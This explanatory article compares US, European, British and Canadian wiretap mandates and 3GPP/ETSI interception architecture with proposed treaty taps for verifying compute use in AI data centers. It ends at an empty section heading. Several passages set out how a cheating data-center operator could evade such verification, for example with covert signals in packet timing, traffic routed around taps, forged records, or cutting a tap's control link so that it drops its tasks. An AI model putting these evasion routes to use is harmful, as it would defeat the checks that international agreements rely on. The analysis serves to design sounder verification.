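# What telephone wiretap mandates and carrier network monitoring teach about treaty taps in AI data centers

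## Background on lawful interception, backbone monitoring and taps in AI clusters

In lawful interception, commonly known as wiretapping, a telecom operator copies a named target's communications for an authority under a court order or other legal authorization. Since the 1990s, most states have required operators to build this capability into their networks before any order arrives. AI governance researchers now propose a superficially similar tool, the treaty tap. States would install these devices on the network links of AI data centers, under an international agreement, to check each other's use of computing power.

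Treaty taps have no track record. The closest experience comes from telephone companies subject to interception mandates, and from carriers, researchers and intelligence agencies that copy traffic from the internet's backbone, its long-distance trunk lines. How far this experience applies to treaty taps depends partly on hardware, but more on who is monitoring whom.

### From clips on a wire to built-in access

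For much of the twentieth century, a telephone line was a pair of copper wires that ran from the subscriber's handset to a switch in the telephone company's local exchange. An investigator with a warrant went to terminals where the wires were accessible, attached two alligator clips and listened. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, describes this as simple and cheap, partly because a single company, AT&T, set the technical standards for nearly the whole country.

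The method worked because one pair of wires carried one subscriber's conversations in a form the human ear could follow, and each telephone number corresponded to a fixed place. Over about two decades, all of this stopped being true. Multiplexing, which came first on business lines, cuts many calls into short slices of time and sends the slices in turn over one wire, so someone tapping the wire hears fragments of many calls. Call forwarding let subscribers redirect calls to another number, so a tap on the home line missed them. Mobile phones had no wire to tap, and a call could pass from one company's switch to another's while the caller drove. After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, even an ordinary long-distance call might run through several carriers, each with its own equipment and its own plans for replacing it. According to the same study, the share of major telephone companies' switches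 that were digital rose from nearly half in 1989 to 80 percent in 1993.

The switch was the one place where a target's traffic still came together, so it became the police's preferred point of access. But a digital switch is a computer that belongs to the carrier and runs the manufacturer's software, so investigators could not clip onto it as they had onto a telephone line. The carrier had to do the tapping for them, and it could do so only if its equipment had the right functions.

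Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA. *Digital Surveillance*, a Congressional Research Service report (Figliola, 2004), describes the act's purpose as preserving officials' ability to conduct electronic surveillance despite new digital technologies and wireless services. The act gave carriers a new duty that applies before any order arrives. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, their equipment must be capable of isolating one subscriber's communications from all others and delivering them to the government. The act gave the police no new right to listen and left the courts' power to approve wiretaps unchanged.

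Europe followed within three months with a softer measure. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 17 January 1995 on the lawful interception of telecommunications* (1995), the member states' governments endorsed a list of police requirements and asked the responsible ministers to implement it with network operators and service providers. The list covers real-time monitoring, interfaces over which operators send the intercepted material, and the exclusion of traffic outside the authorization. According to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, a British minister later told the House of Lords that the Council had endorsed international user requirements and that governments were to take account of them in national policy.

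Statewatch, a group that campaigns for civil liberties in Europe, gives a more critical account in *Council Resolution of 17 January 1995 on the lawful interception of telecommunications*. It reports that governments adopted the resolution by written procedure, without consulting the European Parliament or national parliaments, and published it only in November 1996. It also traces the requirements to the FBI, which, if correct, would explain why the European and American demands look so alike.

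Telephone wiretap mandates share the idea that an operator builds in access before there is a suspect, and an authority names the suspect later. Treaty taps would also use built-in access, but without a named suspect.

### Targeted taps, bulk collection and monitoring by operators

Lawful interception is selective from the start. In the United States, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a judge issues one order authorizing the agency to intercept and another directing the service provider to set up the interception on specified numbers. The application must name an offense from a statutory list and show why ordinary investigation would fail or be too dangerous. The order normally runs for 30 days. The agency may receive the content of the calls, data about them (who called whom, when, from where), or both. European standards call such data intercept-related information. To keep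 the interception secret from the target, the Council of the European Union required that the service "must appear unchanged to the interception subject".

Intelligence agencies that collect in bulk from backbone links work in the opposite order, copying first and selecting afterwards. An optical splitter, a passive component that diverts part of the light in a fiber to a second fiber, provides a copy of everything on the link. Machines then search the copy for addresses, numbers or other features that interest the agency. Most of the people whose messages cross the splitter are of no interest to the agency. The agency may also miss parts of a conversation, because packets on the internet can take different routes to the same destination and some may never cross that fiber.

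Carriers and researchers also monitor networks to find faults, plan capacity, notice attacks or study how the internet behaves. No court orders this monitoring, and it seldom requires the content of messages. Stock exchanges have gone furthest in keeping complete records. Deutsche Börse, which operates the German stock exchange, has disclosed that it runs dozens of devices that capture and timestamp the traffic of traders whose machines are in its data center. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps for Verifying AI Datacenter* (nacicankaya, 2026), a research note that is also the most detailed public proposal for treaty taps, cites this as a precedent because traders may try to hide what they do and regulators want records without gaps. It is a good precedent for the hardware but a weaker one for the politics, because the exchange hosts the devices but the traders are being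 monitored, and the exchange has no obvious reason to falsify the record.

### The networks of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerators, chips that perform the arithmetic of neural networks at high speed. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA, though Google makes its own, called TPUs. A frontier model is too large to fit on one chip, let alone be trained on one, so the chips constantly exchange numbers over a network, which lets them work somewhat like a single machine. Engineers call traffic between machines inside the data center "east-west" and traffic between the data center and the outside world "north-south".

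The innermost links, called scale-up links, connect accelerators within a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. They are extremely fast and mostly copper, which is cheap over a few meters but doesn't work at these speeds over much longer distances. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs this way.

The compute fabric is a switched network, mostly of optical fiber, that connects racks and groups of racks. (Some writers count the scale-up links as its lowest level.) A typical group, called a "scalable unit", might contain 32 servers with 256 GPUs in total. The storage fabric connects the same servers to the file systems. The chips use it to read training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to write checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A fairly ordinary Ethernet network carries users' requests, the model's answers, job scheduling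 and administrator logins. A small number of fibers, called uplinks, connect this network to the outside of the building.

nacicankaya warns that real data centers have no standard layout, and that some operators run storage traffic and user traffic through shared switches. Anyone who wanted to be sure that a certain kind of traffic passed a tap would have to trace every path it could take. The tap's height in the network hierarchy also matters, because a tap captures traffic that crosses its own level or travels further up, and misses traffic that stays below. Traffic to the outside world has to pass the edge of the building, but two GPUs in one rack can exchange data for months without any of it leaving the rack.

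Training sends a lot of data across the compute fabric. Usually, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different shares of the training examples. By the end of a step, each group has computed a gradient, which has one number for each parameter of the model, indicating how to adjust it. The groups must average their gradients before continuing, or the copies would drift apart. At two bytes per number, a model with 100 billion parameters produces 200 gigabytes of gradients per copy at every step, and a run has many steps. When one copy is spread over many chips, those chips also send each other activations, the intermediate results of the calculation.

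Answering questions in text, unlike large-scale training, requires little data to travel beyond the chips that share a copy of the model. Those chips still communicate intensively with each other, but the group mainly receives questions and sends back answers as tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases a proposal on this difference. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections among themselves and a connection to everything else that is wide enough for tokens but too narrow for gradients. Such a group could serve users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run.

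The same contrast makes the compute fabric a good place to look for undeclared training, though that may change. Scher and Thiergart themselves list progress in distributed training, which lets many smaller sites act as one, among the core difficulties of verification. The fast inner domains are also growing. A Google TPU pod can link more than 9,000 accelerators without sending traffic over the network between pods, and nacicankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one such pod without crossing a tap on that network.

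### What a treaty tap would do

Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy a frontier model widely until it has passed certain tests, such as whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Each will want evidence that the other complies, but neither will hand over its own models, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines how states could verify compliance without that disclosure, for activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months. It describes six layers of verification, each of which should yield evidence largely independent of the others: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the states' own intelligence services. The Prover is the party that has to show its compliance, meaning the data center operator or its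 state, and the Verifier is the party that checks.

The Prover begins the procedure by declaring which code its large-scale computing power runs, on which data and with which models.

The taps then collect evidence that the Verifier can use to test the declaration. In Baker and colleagues' version, they log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or perhaps individual chips. Where possible, nacicankaya would keep confidential material out of the log. The tap would record the time, the packet headers (the addressing information at the front of each packet) and a hash of the contents (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them). The Prover would keep the contents and produce them on demand for checking inside a secured facility. This works less well on the compute fabric, where no operator could store everything and where a later recalculation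 may differ slightly from the original and so produce a different hash. There, the taps might have to store the sampled data themselves.

The Verifier later compares the log with the declaration, under no time pressure, to check whether the declared work took place as described and whether it accounts for all the traffic. For example, if a Prover had declared a month of answering customers' questions, regular heavy bursts of traffic between distant racks would need explaining, as would a large read from storage that matches no declared job.

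The two works differ somewhat on where the taps should go. Baker and colleagues think mainly of traffic between chips, and acknowledge that the strongest version, which would capture all of that traffic, would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware close to the chip. Taps further out would capture less and might only supplement other methods. nacicankaya starts instead at the uplinks, because every instruction to the cluster and every result from it has to cross the edge of the building. If the capture there were perfect, no other taps would be necessary. But a Prover could hide messages in the timing of packets or in spare header fields, and the note's rough estimate of what would still leak after countermeasures, around 100 bits per second, has not been tested on real traffic. nacicankaya therefore adds taps on the storage fabric as the next priority, followed by random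 samples from the compute fabric. Mauricio Baker contributed to the research note, so where the two works agree, their agreement is not fully independent.

Taps have limits wherever they are placed. They can only cover data centers that the Verifier knows about, so Baker and colleagues would look for hidden ones by other means, such as tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction. Encrypted traffic is of little use to the Verifier without the keys. Baker and colleagues also expect a margin of error, because a chip's activity has to be inferred from measurements made outside it. That margin suits agreements under which a small amount of undeclared computing does no great harm.

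As of October 2026 no such treaty exists, so no data center runs a treaty tap. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they describe had yet to be built or stress-tested. In April 2026 nacicankaya still listed a working prototype among the next steps, and suggested starting with a small demonstration on machines that only answer users' requests.

### Host and target

| | Lawful interception | Backbone collection | Treaty tap (proposed) |
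|---|---|---|---|
| Who mandates it | The legislature requires the capability; a court or other authority orders each interception | A government, under its intelligence laws | The parties to an international agreement |
| Who hosts the equipment | The telecom operator | Usually the carrier that runs the link | The Prover |
| Who is watched | A named customer, who does not know | Anyone whose traffic crosses the link, mostly without knowing | The Prover, who knows |
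| Who receives the output | The authority named in the order | The intelligence agency | The Verifier; the Prover keeps most of the contents |

Under a treaty, the party that hosts the tap is also its target. A telephone company that copies a customer's calls for the police may resent the expense and worry about its reputation, but it has little at stake in whether the recordings convict or clear the customer. Wiretap law can therefore leave the company to find the right line and separate the target's calls from everyone else's. In the bill that became CALEA, the U.S. Congress provided that an interception inside a carrier's switching premises could start only when one of the carrier's own employees took action, as a protection against abuse by outsiders. The same rule in a treaty would let the party being monitored prevent an interception in its data center from starting.

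Wiretap rules do not assume that all of the carrier's staff can be trusted. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that careless or dishonest employees might be a greater danger than hackers, but it was concerned with individuals who leak the existence of a tap or set one up illegally. The dangers on nacicankaya's list are traffic that bypasses the taps, records that are forged, dropped or delayed, tampered devices, and hidden signals. These are on a different scale because the whole organization that owns the building is behind them, perhaps with a state's help. nacicankaya assumes that the Prover takes part in the procedure and cheats wherever it expects not to be caught.

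Inspection is easier when the host knows about the tap. A wiretap must be kept secret from its target, so the target cannot be asked to inspect it. With a treaty tap, only a few cryptographic keys and perhaps the choice of samples need to be kept secret from the Prover. Baker and colleagues therefore want simple, open designs that both sides examine, and would let the Prover scan the devices and take apart a random selection of them. However, much of what police learn from wiretaps comes from people who talk freely because they do not suspect a tap. A Prover knows where every tap is and what it records, and has as long as it wants to plan around it.

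A treaty between rivals would also be mutual, unlike telephone interception, where police who tap a suspect's line do not have to accept the same tap on their own. Each state would be Verifier abroad and Prover at home. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same device, so a state that asked for a more intrusive tap in its rival's data centers would have to let the rival install that tap in its own.

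## What interception laws oblige operators to build

A treaty that let each side tap the other's data centers would have to specify what operators must build and on which links. The drafters of CALEA faced a similar task in 1994. Carriers, the FBI, privacy groups and the federal courts spent the next twelve years interpreting their wording, and other governments have worded their laws quite differently.

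### Results instead of devices

Section 103 of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (U.S. Congress, 1994) covers equipment that lets a customer "originate, terminate, or direct communications". Within its service area, the carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them in real time, or later if the government agrees. The carrier must also be able to supply call-identifying information, which is dialing or signaling information that identifies the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of each communication, in a form that police can match with the right call. This duty extends only to information "reasonably available to the carrier", and an order that covers only the numbers dialed does not entitle police to the subscriber's physical location.

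The carrier must also provide the material in a format that the government can send over its own lines to a location off the carrier's premises. It must do all this unobtrusively and with minimal interference with anyone's service, while protecting communications that the order does not cover and keeping the interception secret.

Section 103 does not specify a device, and under subsection (b)(1) no law enforcement agency may use the act to require "any specific design" or to prohibit a carrier from adopting any equipment, service or feature. A carrier can put the interception function in its switch software or in a separate box. Since 2006 it can also use an outside company to help meet its obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

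Requiring a result works partly because police hold an order for a particular line and notice if the calls do not arrive. Before CALEA passed, the FBI gave Congress 183 examples of technical obstacles that had kept agencies from fully carrying out authorized surveillance, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2000).

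A Verifier would rarely get this kind of feedback. It would know about the traffic mainly through the tap, so it could hardly distinguish a tap that missed a tenth of the packets from a data center that sent a tenth fewer, unless a power meter or some other source contradicted the log. If the treaty required only a result, the Prover would also design the instrument that produces the evidence against it. That is a good reason to require a specific device, and Baker and colleagues move toward this by proposing that all parties use the same open design.

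Specifying the device is not enough, though, because even a flawless tap misses traffic on any cable that bypasses it. Data centers have no standard layout, so a treaty could not list every link in advance. The most plausible text would prescribe the device but define its coverage by the required result, for example that every path out of the cluster passes through a tap.

The parties would also need the power to prohibit equipment, which CALEA withholds. Section 107 lets a carrier launch a new service before any interception standard exists for it, although the carrier still has to provide the four capabilities. In a data center, a new kind of link would go unmonitored until a compatible tap was available. A treaty would probably have to make operators wait for that tap before using the link, which would be a burden in an industry that keeps moving to faster links.

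A minor provision of section 103 might transfer better to AI data centers. When a mobile subscriber moves onto another company's network, the first carrier loses access to the call but must make sure the government can learn which company has taken it over. A Prover that moved a declared training run from one data center to another could have a similar duty to report where the run went.

### The safe harbor and the punch list

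Section 107 provides a safe harbor so that carriers know when they have done enough to achieve the required result. A carrier counts as compliant if it follows a publicly available standard that an industry association or standards body has adopted for the purpose. Anyone who considers the standard deficient can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, to write rules. Those rules must be cost-effective, protect the privacy of communications that no order covers, and keep the cost to residential customers low.

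The Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents equipment manufacturers, adopted such a standard in December 1997, over the objections of law enforcement agencies. Engineers know it as J-STD-025. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, thought that it gave the police too much. It asked the FCC to remove two features: the location of the antenna that a mobile phone uses at the start and end of a call, and the delivery of packet data. The Justice Department and the FBI thought that it gave them too little and asked for nine more capabilities, which the industry called the "punch list". (The Congressional Research Service counts eleven.)

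In 1999 the FCC kept both disputed features and added six of the nine items, two of them only in part. Industry associations and privacy groups challenged four of the additions in court. The most expensive would have made carriers report every digit a caller dials after the call connects. The other three covered people joining, leaving or going on hold in a conference call; the target's use of features such as call forwarding; and network signals such as busy tones.

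The case depended on how broadly the FCC could read the four words in the definition of call-identifying information. The FCC had counted a call-waiting tone as the "origin" of a communication and a busy signal as its "termination". The D.C. Circuit found no explanation for this in the FCC's order and struck down all four items. The court noted that Congress had given the industry "the first crack at developing standards", so the FCC could not override the industry's definitions without identifying what was wrong with them.

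The judges also found that the FCC had not justified a cost increase of more than 45 percent and had neglected privacy. The digits a caller presses after a call connects can include account numbers for an automated bank line or passwords for voicemail. The government argued that police could collect all of these digits with an order that requires only an officer's certification that the information is relevant to an investigation, a far lower standard than for a wiretap warrant.

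The court did leave antenna locations in the standard, partly because a landline number had usually revealed where the telephone was. It also kept packet data, although the carriers insisted that they could not separate packet headers from contents. The FBI insisted that police equipment could separate them.

The challengers' victory only delayed the requirements. In April 2002 the FCC found that CALEA authorized all of the capabilities after all, and it gave carriers until the end of June to provide them.

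The industry in this dispute had no wish to help suspects hide; it objected to extra work and expense. A manufacturer with that motive stops once its product meets the standard, but a Prover with an undeclared project might spend heavily to find out what the standard leaves out. If the standard were public, as section 107 requires, the Prover could read it to learn what the tap misses. If the treaty also had a safe harbor, exploiting the gap would remain legal until the parties agreed on an amendment. The punch list took more than four years to settle, even with a regulator and a court to decide the matter. Under a treaty with no such authority, a state that benefited from a gap could refuse to close it.

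An honest Prover would still have good reason to want a safe harbor, because without one a rival could keep declaring its taps inadequate, either to get more intrusive ones installed or to excuse leaving the agreement. The parties could perhaps limit the protection to the equipment. An operator that had correctly installed an approved tap would not be in violation if the tap's design proved inadequate, but it would still have to account for any traffic that contradicted its declaration.

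CALEA's enforcement rules are a worse fit for treaty taps. A court can order a carrier to comply only if compliance is reasonably achievable and the police have no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities. A layered scheme like Baker and colleagues' deliberately provides alternatives, so under a rule like CALEA's, a Prover could cite the power meters as a reason not to repair the taps. The fine of up to $10,000 a day would also mean little to the operator of a frontier data center, and even less to a state.

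### The IETF's refusal

A safe harbor of this kind depends on a standards body that is willing to write the standards. In RFC 2804, a policy statement from May 2000, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an international group of engineers that writes many of the internet's core protocols, declined to consider wiretapping requirements when creating its standards. It argued that laws differ too much between countries for an international body to design for them, and that tapping functions would make protocols more complex and therefore less secure, even for people who aren't being tapped. It still wanted those who designed interception methods to describe them openly, so that others could find the flaws.

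After the IETF declined to write standards for intercepting internet traffic, ETSI in Europe and industry bodies in the United States wrote them, often a separate one for each kind of service. Cisco, which makes routers, published its own architecture through the IETF in 2004 as an informational document, not a standard. The FCC said in 2006 that it did not plan to intervene in the standards work for broadband. The IETF's refusal is probably one reason why internet equipment commonly passes a copy of the traffic to a separate probe, while modern telephone switches have interception built in.

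A treaty would remove the IETF's objection about conflicting laws, because the parties would have agreed on one requirement before the engineers started. The objection about complexity would remain, and it is a reason to prefer a tap that copies the signal from outside over one built into the fabric's own protocols. The telecom experience suggests that keeping the tap separate from the protocols is workable.

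It is less clear who would write the standard for the tap. Many of the people who know these networks best work for the companies that make the chips or run the clusters. CALEA could let the industry write the standard first because the industry was not the target of the wiretaps. If a treaty copied that arrangement, the Prover and its suppliers would choose what the Verifier sees. A joint body of engineers from both sides would avoid this, but it would have no equivalent of the FCC to settle disagreements between them.

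### Lists, notices and regulations

Other governments have done more of the drafting themselves. The list of police requirements that the Council of the European Union endorsed in 1995 describes required results, much as CALEA does, but it gave industry no right to draft the technical standards first. National law had to turn the list into duties for operators, with standards such as ETSI's supplying the engineering details.

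Under the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister can serve an individual operator with a technical capability notice, which sets out the capabilities that operator must maintain. A judicial commissioner has to approve the notice, and the operator may not disclose it without permission, so outsiders know little about what the notices contain. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) states only that the UK government "reportedly" demanded access to the encrypted data of Apple's users, which led to a legal challenge.

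Canada is still debating Bill C-22, which the government introduced in March 2026. The bill would require companies to develop "technical capabilities, including capabilities related to extracting and organizing information". The cabinet would set the details by regulation for a class of "core providers". A provider would not have to comply if doing so would create a "systemic vulnerability" in its service.

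The House of Commons passed the bill on June 18, 2026, after rushing it through committee study, report stage and third reading in a single day, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). A Senate committee finished its review on November 25 and sent the bill back to the full Senate with 11 amendments. One requires measures to be "necessary and proportionate", and another tightens the definition of a systemic vulnerability. On November 29, NetNewsLedger's *Canada’s week ahead includes Nutrition North reforms, GDP and jobs data* (2026) gave no date for a final vote.

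The Canadian bill would let the government require providers to keep metadata (records of who communicated, when and where) for up to six months, even if they do not already collect it. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, reports that the committee rejected an amendment to limit the requirement to metadata that providers already collect. Officials had told senators that such a limit would undermine a key goal of the bill, and gave cell tower signaling as an example of what they wanted kept. Geist, a law professor and critic of the bill, concludes that companies would have to collect the data or leave the country.

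A treaty would have to side with Canada's officials on this point, because a data center has no business reason to keep hashes of its storage traffic for a foreign government. If a treaty copied CALEA's limit to information "reasonably available to the carrier", a Prover could avoid much of its duty by configuring its network to record very little.

Two other elements of these laws look useful for a treaty. A British-style notice could serve as a site-specific annex, although each side would need to see the other's annexes. Bill C-22 would let officials enter business premises without a warrant to check compliance, as a lawyer who opposes this power explains in Western Standard's *Justice Centre warns Bill C-22 threatens Canadians’ online privacy*. CALEA has no such inspection power, and a treaty would almost certainly need one. But both elements rely on a government's authority over companies,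 whereas a Verifier has only the authority that the Prover's state has granted it and can withdraw.

### Private networks

CALEA's drafters defined a telecommunications carrier by what telephone companies did in 1994, which was to transmit or switch communications "as a common carrier for hire". They exempted information services, such as email and online data storage, and equipment that supports private networks. To keep up with new technology, they let the FCC extend the act to any service that was "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", if the FCC found this to be in the public interest.

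In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to clarify how the act applied to new services. In 2005 the FCC extended it to companies that provide broadband over their own facilities and to internet telephone (VoIP) services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. It reasoned that both kinds of company switch and transmit communications, that broadband had replaced the telephone line as the way to reach the internet, and that VoIP had replaced the telephone call.

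The FCC had already classified broadband as an information service under another statute that defined the term almost identically, so for CALEA it treated broadband as a hybrid. The act covered the switching and transmission but not a provider's email storage and web hosting.

The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, challenged the order with several other groups. They lost two to one in the D.C. Circuit in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The majority held that the FCC's reading was reasonable, which was all the law required. Judge Harry Edwards, who dissented, called the FCC's central argument "utter gobbledygook". He pointed out that every information service reaches its users by telecommunications, so if the FCC could split off that component, the exemption would protect nothing.

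Universities also worried about the large networks they run themselves. The FCC confirmed in a footnote that a private network is exempt as long as its members use it to communicate with one another or to retrieve shared information. But where the network meets the internet, whoever provides "the facilities that support the connection" has to comply with CALEA. The universities feared that the FCC would use this to extend the requirements from the internet connection to the rest of the campus network. The court refused to rule on that possibility because it had not happened yet.

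Almost everything in an AI data center would probably fall outside these rules. A chatbot generates information and makes it available over telecommunications, so it looks like an information service. The storage and compute fabrics carry traffic between one operator's own machines, so they look like private networks. Only the connection to the internet would still be covered, so a treaty that copied these exemptions would require taps only on the uplinks.

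The exemption does little to hinder the police. They miss calls between two desks in the same office, but a carrier handles any call a suspect makes to someone outside. In treaty verification, the internal traffic is often the evidence. The note by nacicankaya would also start with the uplinks, but does not rely on them alone. An operator could bring in its training data ahead of time, and the gradients of a run lasting months would then stay on the exempt internal network. The exemption might even cover fiber between two of the operator's own sites, which a training run split between them would use.

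A treaty would do better to define the covered links by their capabilities, such as how many accelerators they join and at what speed, regardless of who owns them. A high threshold could exempt ordinary company networks. But any fixed threshold or list of link types will become outdated as traffic moves from the compute fabric to the faster links inside it.

CALEA's replacement clause is a possible model for a treaty, because a similar clause would extend the taps to any new kind of link that took over the traffic. But the FCC had the power to apply the clause over the universities' objections, and states are unlikely to give an international body that power over their own data centers.

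Canada's government has instead chosen a broad definition from the start. Juno News' *Liberal surveillance bill could reach banks, dating apps, AI and more* reports that the public safety minister told senators the term "electronic service provider" in Bill C-22 is "deliberately broad". A broad definition in a treaty would need renegotiating less often, but it would be harder to agree on at first because each state would have to open more of its own networks before it knew how much the taps would reveal.

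## How intercepted traffic is selected, copied and handed over

Interception laws set out what operators must deliver and leave most of the engineering to technical standards. 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards organizations, specifies how mobile networks work and where interception fits into them. ETSI, one of the seven, defines many of the messages that interception equipment exchanges. 3GPP's *Lawful Interception (LI) architecture and functions* (2025), part of Release 19, describes the overall design of interception in 4G and 5G networks. ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Internal Network Interfaces; Part 1* (2026), updated in March, defines X1, the interface through which an operator controls its interception equipment.

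A treaty tap would need some of the same machinery as a wiretap, because it also has to record traffic and send the record to someone outside the building. It would not need the parts that find one person's traffic among that of millions of customers.

### Following a warrant through the network

Suppose a court authorizes the police to intercept everything a suspect sends and receives on a 5G phone. The police, or in some countries the court itself, send the warrant to the operator over a handover interface called HI1, which can be an electronic connection or a manual process. The order identifies the target, for example by phone number. It also specifies which services to intercept, the network address of the monitoring facility that will receive the material, and whether the police want content, intercept-related information or both. It can include filters that narrow the interception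 further, for example to save bandwidth.

The order also carries a Lawful Interception Identifier (LIID). An agency may have many interceptions running with one operator, so it uses the LIID to match each delivery to the warrant that authorized it.

Inside the operator, the order goes to the administration function. One part, the control function, keeps the master record of warrants and a list of all equipment that can intercept. 3GPP assumes this function runs on dedicated machines that only staff cleared for interception can reach. Another part, the provisioning function, passes instructions to the rest of the network. It sometimes runs on the operator's ordinary infrastructure, and 3GPP forbids it from holding the full list of targets.

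The instructions travel over X1 to the points of interception, which recognize the target's traffic and copy it. ETSI calls an interception at one device a "task". Each task has its own random identifier (the XID), one or more criteria for recognizing the traffic, and a destination for the copies. If there are several criteria, the traffic must match all of them. The device normally has five seconds to reply to an instruction. If it needs longer, it acknowledges the instruction and later reports whether it succeeded.

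In 5G, the part of the network that sets up data sessions is separate from the part that forwards packets, so the operator needs a triggering function. When the suspect's phone opens a session, this function sends the forwarding equipment the rules for recognizing the suspect's packets and the destination for the copies. It must also check that the interception remains in the correct state and end it when necessary.

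The points of interception send the copies in two streams. X2 carries intercept-related information, such as when the phone registered with the network. X3 carries the content, packet by packet. Both include timestamps and correlation data, so the police can match a record of a session to what the suspect sent during it.

In the usual arrangement, both streams pass through mediation and delivery functions before reaching the police. These functions convert the streams into the format the agency expects, then send the intercept-related information over an interface called HI2 and the content over HI3. If two agencies have warrants for the same suspect, the mediation functions can deliver to both.

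The capture equipment does not need the LIID. It labels its output with the XID, and the administration function sends the mediation functions the LIID or LIIDs that correspond to each XID. Two warrants for one suspect can share a task or have separate tasks, depending on how the operator sets up its system.

The police cannot see inside the operator's network, so they have few ways to check any of this. 3GPP's HI4 interface lets the mediation functions notify them that an interception has started, changed or stopped. Equipment must support HI4, but each country decides whether to use it. Even where it is used, the notice confirms only that the mediation functions have the right settings, not that the capture equipment is copying everything it should.

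### Authentication and lost connections

X1 connections use TLS, the encryption protocol that protects websites. Both ends present digital certificates, and the identifier in each message must match the sender's certificate. Under 3GPP's design, the operator's administration function issues these certificates. That is reasonable if the operator is trustworthy, but a Prover with the same power could certify a fake tap. A Verifier would need to control the keys of the taps it relies on.

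ETSI also strongly discourages manufacturers from adding other ways to control interception equipment, such as a local administrator login. If a device has one, it must log every action taken through it, and the results must be visible and reversible through the administration function. A treaty could adopt the same rule, except that the log would have to reach the Verifier.

ETSI distinguishes warnings, such as a device running short of resources, from faults, which include anything that loses traffic. A device must report a fault when it begins and keep a record of which tasks are in fault. It can also report when it last intercepted something and how many bytes it has sent on each stream, but may omit these figures if it doesn't track them. The operator can learn from these reports that data are missing but can't recover the data from them. Buffering during an outage depends on the equipment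 and standards that handle delivery, because X1 is only the control channel.

A telecom operator rarely gains from a gap in the recorded traffic, but a Prover could cause one on purpose, so a treaty would need more than prompt fault reports. It could limit how much traffic may go unrecorded before the data center operator has to shut the link, and require a buffer large enough to cover ordinary outages.

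The way devices handle a lost control connection would also have to change. The administration function sends each device a message at least once a minute by default. If a device receives no message for an hour, it reports a fault. If nobody acknowledges the report within a minute, the device deletes all its tasks. If someone acknowledges it but no further message arrives, the device waits two more hours and then deletes them.

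ETSI intends this deletion as a security measure, and operators can turn it off. It makes sense for a wiretap, since a device that has lost contact with its controller should probably not keep a list of suspects and go on copying their calls. In a treaty tap, the same default would let the Prover stop the monitoring by unplugging a cable and waiting. The tap should instead keep recording with its last settings, and if it can't record, the link should stop carrying traffic. This would give the Prover a strong reason to keep the tap working, but a faulty or sabotaged tap could then disrupt a rival's data center.

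### Inside the switch, at a router or in a separate probe

3GPP allows a point of interception to be part of the equipment that handles the traffic or separate from it. The choice affects what the interception misses and whose equipment the authority has to trust.

An advantage of built-in interception is that the switch already identifies which subscriber is calling and can often read traffic that is encrypted elsewhere on the route. But built-in interception misses calls that the switch does not handle and anything the manufacturer's software fails to copy. The authority has to trust that software and the operator who runs it.

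New equipment may also start carrying traffic before anyone has set up interception on it. Many network functions are now programs that management software can start and stop automatically. A new one may begin handling users' traffic only milliseconds after it appears in the network's directory, which leaves no time to test interception. 3GPP therefore requires operators to configure and test interception before a network function goes live, and has the management software notify the interception system as soon as it begins to create one. A treaty could apply an equivalent rule to data center links, which operators also add and rearrange, by barring each link from carrying live traffic until its tap has passed a test.

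In an AI cluster, the counterpart of built-in interception would be a modified switch chip. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* considers changing the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs within a rack so that they copy a sample of the traffic. This would cover copper links, which an optical splitter can't tap. But only the chip's manufacturer could make the change, and the Verifier would have to rely on a complicated chip from one of the Prover's suppliers.

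Carriers can also copy traffic at routers. In the architecture that Cisco published in 2004 as RFC 3924, a mediation device uses a standard network management protocol to send a router instructions on which packets to copy. The router forwards the original packets and sends duplicates to the mediation device, which prepares them for the agency. The router selects packets by address, so another system has to supply the target's current address, for example the server that assigns it when the customer logs in. The router misses packets that take another route or pass before the instructions arrive, and if overloaded it may fail to copy some of the packets that it should. The authority has to trust the router's manufacturer and everyone who can send instructions to the router.

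A separate probe receives its copy of the traffic from an optical splitter on the fiber or from a mirror port on a switch. The network equipment can't control what a splitter sends to the probe, whereas the switch selects what goes to a mirror port. A probe on a splitter still receives traffic only from that fiber and lacks the keys and subscriber records that the switch holds, so it has to use the packets themselves or information from the operator to identify whose traffic it is. Relying on this probe means trusting its maker and whoever controls the cabling, rather than the network equipment.

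A probe on a splitter looks like the best of these arrangements for a treaty, because the Verifier does not need to trust the Prover's switches and routers. The probe still depends on cables in the Prover's building, and someone has to check that it is attached to the right ones.

### The hash-and-challenge protocol

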